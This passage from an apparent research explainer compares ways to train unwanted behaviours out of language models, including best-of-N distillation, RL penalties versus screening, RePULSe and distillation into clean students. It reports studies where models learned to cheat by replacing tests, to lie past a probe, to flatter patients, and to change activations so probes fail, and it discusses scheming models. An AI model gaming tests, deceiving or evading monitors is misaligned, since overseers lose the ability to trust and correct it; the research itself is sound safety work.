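| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Unlearning | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Original model, no suppression | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |

The correction from plain SFT lasted less well than those from GRPO or PEARL here, but the corrected model still became less misaligned than the original did after training on the same data. The return of the fault may therefore be partly new learning, which could happen in any model. Training on unrelated reasoning examples reduced the SFT-corrected model's rate of this fault from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent.

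He and colleagues suggest that ordinary training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a response. If a corrected model begins badly, it may continue as it did before the correction. A developer trying to remove flattery could test this by giving the chatbot the opening of a gushing comment and checking whether it finishes with honest criticism. They could also sample several endings to that opening and fine-tune on the best, but the results for prefix-SFT suggest that this may not make the correction much more durable.

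### Checking whether the behaviour is gone

The developer should test the model on prompts that were not used for training or for choosing λ, N or the final version of the model. He et al. tested the second organism on 48 prompts that they had not used in training or in the main test. The SFT-corrected model gave harmful answers 4.7 per cent of the time, slightly more than in the main test, and PEARL was again the most durable method.

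It also helps to check the trained model with a second detector, because the one used for selection will miss the same cases again. Measured rates can vary widely between detectors. Three alternative judging models rated about 4, 8 and 12 per cent of the SFT-corrected model's answers as harmful. The judge with the highest figure also flagged 13 per cent of the original model's answers, so a developer should grade the original and corrected models with the same detector.

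Some test prompts should resemble the setting in which the behaviour first appeared, with the same subjects, formats and instructions. Suppose that a chatbot flatters users in 20 per cent of conversations of a certain kind, and that one in every thousand conversations is of that kind. A test of 3,000 random conversations would miss the flattery about 55 per cent of the time, while a test of 15 conversations of the right kind would miss it less than 4 per cent of the time. It is difficult to know which kind to test, however. Dubiński and colleagues note that someone who hasn't seen the harmful training data is unlikely to guess the cue that triggers the behaviour.

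Capability checks can show that a model has stopped an unwanted behaviour without learning to do the task correctly. In He and colleagues' study, unlearning reduced Qwen3-4B's cheating, in which it chose the suggested answer, to 0.6 per cent, but the model chose the right answer on only 0.7 per cent of the questions with hints.

If other people will fine-tune the model, the developer should first fine-tune it further and repeat the tests. The developer can train on unrelated data to check whether ordinary fine-tuning could bring the behaviour back, and on examples of the behaviour to measure how easily the model relearns it. Training the original model on the same data lets the developer tell whether the old behaviour has returned or the model has learned it from the new data.

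Even a test with no failures leaves some uncertainty. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the behaviour never appears in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20 (2.996). The rate could still be 1 in 100 after 300 such trials, or 1 in 1,000 after 3,000. At 1 in 1,000, a chatbot that comments on a million poems a month could give a thousand flattering comments.

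If the detector misses some cases, the limit rises to about 3/(r × n), where r is the detector's recall and n is the number of trials. For example, with a recall of 0.55, 3,000 trials without a flag give a limit of about 1 in 550.

Repeated samples from the same prompts also give less evidence about other prompts than their number suggests. A test with 100 samples from each of eight prompts has 800 trials, which gives a limit of about 0.4 per cent for those eight prompts. But if some prompts bring out the behaviour and others don't, the test has only eight independent data points, and up to 31 per cent of similar prompts could still bring it out. With 48 prompts, that limit falls to 6 per cent, so adding prompts is usually more useful than adding samples.

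Very rare failures occur in fine-tuned models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 responses from one model. At that rate, a test of 3,000 responses would find no failures about 79 per cent of the time. Even the full count leaves the true rate uncertain, with a range of roughly 3 to 16 in 100,000.

Other methods try to estimate such rates with fewer samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* extrapolates from settings that make the failure more common. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) searches the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. It adapts multilevel splitting, which treats a rare event as a series of more likely steps. For example, if an event requires three steps, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of happening once the previous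 steps have happened, the event's probability is 1 in 1,000, but each step is easy to measure.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that safety training can leave rare failures behind, and estimates their probability for a fixed prompt. The method could estimate how often a chatbot still flatters the user in reply to one request about a poem, but the developer would still have to find the other prompts that bring the behaviour back.

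## How the method compares with other uses of the same scores

A developer who has built a reward that penalises flattery can use it in at least four ways: to select a response each time someone uses the chatbot, to choose the highest-scoring responses for SFT, to pair better responses with worse ones for DPO, or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

| Method | Extra cost per answer | Bad samples | What limits the pressure on the reward | A behaviour seen once in thousands of samples |
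|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection at the moment of use | N − 1 more responses, plus scoring | Discarded | N | Discarded whenever the detector flags it |
| Best-of-N, then SFT | None | Discarded before training | N and the number of rounds | Almost no signal |
| Preference pairs, then DPO | None | Training pushes them down | The fixed set of pairs | Signal only from pairs that contain it |
| Reinforcement learning | None | Training pushes them down | KL penalty and length of training | A few direct penalties |

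The methods also differ in the training, data and scoring they require. Selecting an answer at the moment of use requires no training, but the reward model and detector have to run for every answer. SFT needs only the winners. DPO needs a contrast between two samples, so if all eight comments flatter, they supply a winner for SFT but no useful pair for DPO. Reinforcement learning needs new samples and new scores throughout training.

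### Selection at the moment of use

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the best of eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, which requires generating 80,000 responses. Selecting the best of eight each time the model is used requires seven extra responses per answer, so the extra responses exceed 80,000 after about 11,400 answers. A chatbot that comments on a million poems a month gives that many answers in about eight hours. The comparison leaves out scoring and fine-tuning, but for a busy chatbot distillation clearly takes less compute.

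In return, selection lets the developer change λ at any time without retraining. It also works on prompts unlike any in a training set, as long as the detector works on them too.

Best-of-N sampling is much better than fine-tuning at stopping rare behaviours. If one response in 5,000 insults the user and the detector is perfect, choosing between two samples reduces the rate to one in 25 million. If the detector misses a tenth of insults and those get the same quality scores as other responses, the rate is about one in 50,000. A developer could combine the two methods by fine-tuning first and then selecting from a few samples.

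### Preference pairs and reinforcement learning

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using the same detector-based labels for both. The dataset had about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful response and a deceptive one that contradicted information in the prompt. In one example, an app's records list a fault that showed unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

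A probe flagged suspected lies. The labelling scheme gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. This resembles the earlier example in which missed flattery always outscores honest comments, but the labels here were partly random, so an undetected lie beat a truthful response about 73 per cent of the time.

When the probe's recall was below about 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied in more than 85 per cent of its answers after GRPO. After DPO, it lied in fewer than 25 per cent at realistic levels of recall. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, because GRPO tries several responses to each prompt and learns which get the highest reward, while DPO learns from only one fixed pair per prompt. At a recall of about 0.7, a strong KL penalty brought lying under GRPO close to zero, while with a weak penalty about 90 per cent of responses were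 undetected lies.

The experiment didn't include best-of-N distillation, but a single round probably falls somewhere between the two. The candidates come from the model itself, so an undetected lie can be selected. However, the model can't develop new kinds of lie in response to the scores, and for N = 8 the distribution of selected responses has a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats from the base model. Each further round makes the method more like reinforcement learning. The dataset had no measure of how useful a response was, so the experiment can't show whether the more honest models were also less helpful.

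### Penalising flagged responses or screening them out

Reinforcement learning can also discard flagged responses instead of penalising them. This is called screening, and it is the closest counterpart to best-of-N sampling with a hard filter, because the model learns nothing from flagged responses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared screening with penalties in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, building on a smaller benchmark they published in December 2025.

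In both studies, Qwen3-4B learned to solve programming problems through GRPO. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests would evaluate the program. If the program defined its own run_tests, that function replaced the real tests, and the model could earn full marks for a wrong answer. Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to in only 0.09 per cent of responses, so the benchmark tests whether a method prevents cheating rather than whether it removes it. After 200 training steps without a safeguard, the model cheated in 79 per cent of evaluations, and in another 14 per cent it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

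The 2025 benchmark trained three models with different random seeds for each remedy. The penalty was equal to the reward for a correct program.

| Detector | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe | No run learned to cheat | One run in three learned to cheat |
| Judging model | Substantial protection | Two runs in three learned to cheat |

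During training with the penalty, the probe was about 80 per cent accurate and the judging model only about 50 per cent. With simulated detectors that made random errors, penalties again prevented cheating more reliably than screening. But models penalised using a 90 per cent accurate detector still cheated 15 per cent of the time on average, because one of the three runs went wrong. At the same detector accuracy, screening reduced programming ability by about 2 percentage points less than the penalty did.

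Even with perfect labels, screening removed only successful cheats, so it did not discourage related habits. The model increasingly replaced the tests, including in correct programs. Best-of-N distillation has the same weakness. Screening can also remove so many responses that the few cheats it misses make up a large share of what remains.

A penalty can discourage even the cheats that the detector misses. In this benchmark, a response earned 0.5 for its format and another 3 for passing the tests. If the detector catches 90 per cent of cheats and the penalty is 3, the average reward for cheating is

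0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure scores 0.5, which is still less than cheating scores on average. Raising the penalty to 4 lowers the average for cheating to −0.1, so an honest failure then scores higher. A larger penalty doesn't help best-of-N sampling in this way, because an undetected cheat still scores 3.5, more than any honest failure.

Penalties have this advantage only if the model cannot predict which cheats the detector will miss, but real detectors tend to miss particular kinds. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalties from rule-based detectors stopped the cheats the rules covered, but the model still learned the others. The paper proposes leaving the reward unchanged and using the detector only to decide which of the model's parameters to update.

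The 2026 study used ten seeds and 400 training steps, and its results were less favourable to penalties. Its main probe was trained on general examples of deception, whereas the 2025 probe was trained on examples of cheating on similar problems. In most runs with penalties from either the new probe or a judging model, the model learned to cheat. Simulated detectors that were 70 or 90 per cent accurate but made random errors did at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. Developers should therefore check which cases a detector misses as well as how often it is wrong.

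Penalties also changed the model's internal activations in ways that made the probe less reliable. Screening prevented this, although in some runs the model still learned cheats that the probe had missed from the start. Wong and colleagues now recommend screening with probes, but found no benefit from screening with judging models. Penalties can still work well with a suitable probe, as they did for Jiang and colleagues, whose probes were trained on examples of cheating in code.

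Wong and colleagues also tested sycophancy in a medical chat, where each patient's question ended by suggesting a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned a reward of 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. It learned to agree with patients more often, even though correct answers earned more. A penalty based on a probe with a high threshold made no difference. Screening with a lower threshold, combined with easier questions, reduced sycophancy by 22 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. A penalty from a stronger judging model, with similar adjustments, worked just as well.

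With a lower threshold, the probe caught 75 per cent of sycophantic responses instead of 18, but it also flagged 48 per cent of the others instead of 10. A similar change could help best-of-N distillation, where a developer can draw more samples to replace wrongly flagged responses. If 30 per cent of comments on a poem were flattering, the lower threshold would reduce the share of flattering comments among those left unflagged from 28 to 17 per cent.

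Screening did not beat penalties in every task. When the model learned to invent facts in biographies, screening with a probe did slightly worse than a penalty, and neither helped much. A stronger judging model with a lower threshold reduced fabrication by 86 percentage points, so improving the detector mattered far more than choosing between screening and penalties.

### Behaviours too rare to select against

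Suppose again that one response in 5,000 insults the user, and that a developer draws eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts. About 16 of the 80,000 responses contain an insult. Choosing one response per prompt at random would put about two of these in the training set. Even perfect selection would replace only those two examples out of 10,000 to remove insults, so the model learns almost nothing about insults from SFT on the selected responses.

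Reinforcement learning can penalise all 16, but it runs into the same difficulty later. As training makes the behaviour rarer, fewer samples contain it, and the model gets fewer direct corrections. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* proposes a method called RePULSe to deal with this. It trains a second model to look for responses that the main model might give and that have a low reward. The target for the second model is

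probability of searching for y ∝ P(y) × e^(−βR(y))

where P(y) is the main model's probability of response y, R(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. The target changes as the main model learns, so the search keeps moving to whatever bad responses are still likely.

Each training step then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to raise the average reward of the main model's own responses. A separate term, which is SFT in reverse, lowers the probability of the bad responses that the search found. BoNBoN also lowers the probability of bad responses, but it takes them from the same N samples as the best response, so it would rarely find an insult.

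The first test was small enough for the researchers to calculate probabilities exactly. A small model, DistilGPT2, completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, and an output counted as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly made these words less likely, then made little further progress. RePULSe made them much less likely still, with almost the same average reward.

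The researchers then used chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. They gave each method the same number of samples, so RePULSe updated the main model half as often. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the share of very low-scoring responses. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only where such responses were least common. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated additions to a prompt, but that test used only ten prompts.

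The experiments used the same reward model to train the chat models and to determine which responses were bad, so the results don't show that RePULSe would reduce failures that the reward model misses. In settings with a weaker KL penalty, where training takes longer to level off, ordinary reinforcement learning with twice as many updates did better than RePULSe. The method also trains a model to misbehave, which could be dangerous if a capable version leaked.

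For best-of-N distillation, an option that takes less compute is to search for prompts that bring out the behaviour more often. If 5 per cent of responses to such prompts contain insults, a random set of 10,000 responses would include about 500 with insults, so selection would make a real difference. The improvement might not carry over to ordinary prompts.

### How much data selection and SFT need

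*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using n training examples. The first is SFT on good responses. The second trains a reward model on scored samples from the base model, then uses best-of-N sampling for every answer. In the paper's simplified setting, a response is a string of T bits that is either right or wrong.

SFT needs less data when the kind of model being trained can reproduce the good responses exactly. If only the last bit of a response counts, the upper bounds on the error are proportional to

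SFT: d × log T / n

best-of-N: d × T × log n / (n × −log(1 − α))

where d measures how complex the set of possible models is, and α is the lowest chance, on any prompt, that the base model gives a right answer. Longer responses therefore increase the SFT bound only slowly, but can increase the best-of-N bound in proportion to their length. If the whole response counts, best-of-N also depends only on log T.

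The bound for best-of-N is also much worse when good responses are rare. Reducing α from 0.7 to 0.01 makes the bound about 120 times larger. In the flattery example, α is this low for poems on which the chatbot almost never writes an honest comment.

Best-of-N sampling can do better than SFT when the model can't reproduce the good responses exactly. SFT trains the model to match every token, even if only the last one matters, and to continue from correct text instead of from its own mistakes. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case in which SFT gets no reward at all, although one of the available models would get full reward. Best-of-N can still do well there if the reward model is accurate and the base model sometimes gives a right answer. In another case, where the training responses come from a different source than the ideal rule, both methods succeed with enough data, but best-of-N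 can need much less.

Best-of-N distillation combines the two approaches, and the theory doesn't cover the combination. It probably has the requirements of both, since the base model must sometimes produce a good response and the student must be able to imitate it.

### Grading the student's own responses token by token

SFT on stored winners gives the student little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If a chatbot starts a comment with gushing praise, it has entered a situation that the winning comments rarely contain. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes a method that trains on such situations directly. The student writes a response, and a teacher model grades each token by how likely it would have been to write that token itself. Training reduces the average of

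log P(token under student) − log P(token under teacher)

over the student's own responses. This is the reverse KL divergence, the same direction that variational best-of-N uses.

Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own responses, but it usually gives one score for the whole response. That score might show that a comment was too flattering, but not which part was the problem. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, so the student can learn more from each response.

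The method needs a teacher that doesn't flatter and whose token probabilities the developer can see. A penalised reward can't replace the teacher because it scores only complete responses, but the developer can use it to compare possible teachers. The teacher could be the same model as the student, with an instruction to give honest criticism. It would then be safer to keep the teacher fixed, because in earlier experiments repeated self-distillation made models more willing to help with harmful requests. The teacher must also be able to recover when a response starts badly. If it continues a gushing opening with more praise, it will train the student to do the same.

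### Moving the skill to a different student

Best-of-N distillation usually trains a model that already has the unwanted behaviour. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes training a different model that doesn't have it. The proposal is mainly about powerful models that may be scheming, which means pretending to share their developers' goals while working against them. A weaker model, or the pretrained model from before reinforcement learning, would learn the powerful model's skills by imitating carefully chosen responses.

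Suppose that reinforcement learning has made a model good at programming but has also taught it to cheat, and that the cheating has led to more serious misalignment. The developer would proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model to stop cheating on a particular set of tasks. This might be easy even if the deeper problem remains.
2. Collect its responses to those tasks and filter out any remaining cheats.
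3. Train the original pretrained model on the filtered responses.

The new model would learn to program without ever being rewarded for cheating. Filtering might work better at this point than during the original reinforcement learning, when cheating responses may be so common that removing them would also remove much of what the model learns about programming. Reinforcement learning also puts pressure on the model to get past the filter, while SFT on a fixed set of responses does not. Redwood Research adds that copying skills back into the pretrained model takes very little compute compared with the original reinforcement learning, so a developer could try several versions.

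The proposal requires a student that doesn't already have the problem, which is more plausible for today's pretrained models than for much more powerful ones. The teacher must be able to demonstrate the skill without the behaviour, and the filter must catch subtle examples of the behaviour, including any that a scheming teacher planted. The clean responses must also not pass on the problem in some other way. Redwood Research warns that they could contain enough information about the teacher for the student to develop a similar internal structure. If training tends to produce scheming in any sufficiently capable model, the method probably won't help.

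Redwood Research does not report an experiment on the full proposal, and the related evidence is mixed. In the arithmetic-game experiment described earlier, removing every cheating example kept cheating near zero. But GPT-4o-mini still learned to cheat from honest programs written under a prompt that encouraged cheating, and some of Gemini's habits disappeared only when the relevant responses came from a different teacher model.

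The programming benchmark with replaceable tests would suit a direct trial, because Qwen3-4B almost never cheats before training. Researchers could let one copy learn to cheat, collect its solutions to tasks where cheating is impossible, and fine-tune a fresh copy on those solutions. They would then need to check whether the fresh copy had gained the programming skill, whether it cheated when it had the chance, and how quickly it learned to cheat under further reinforcement learning.
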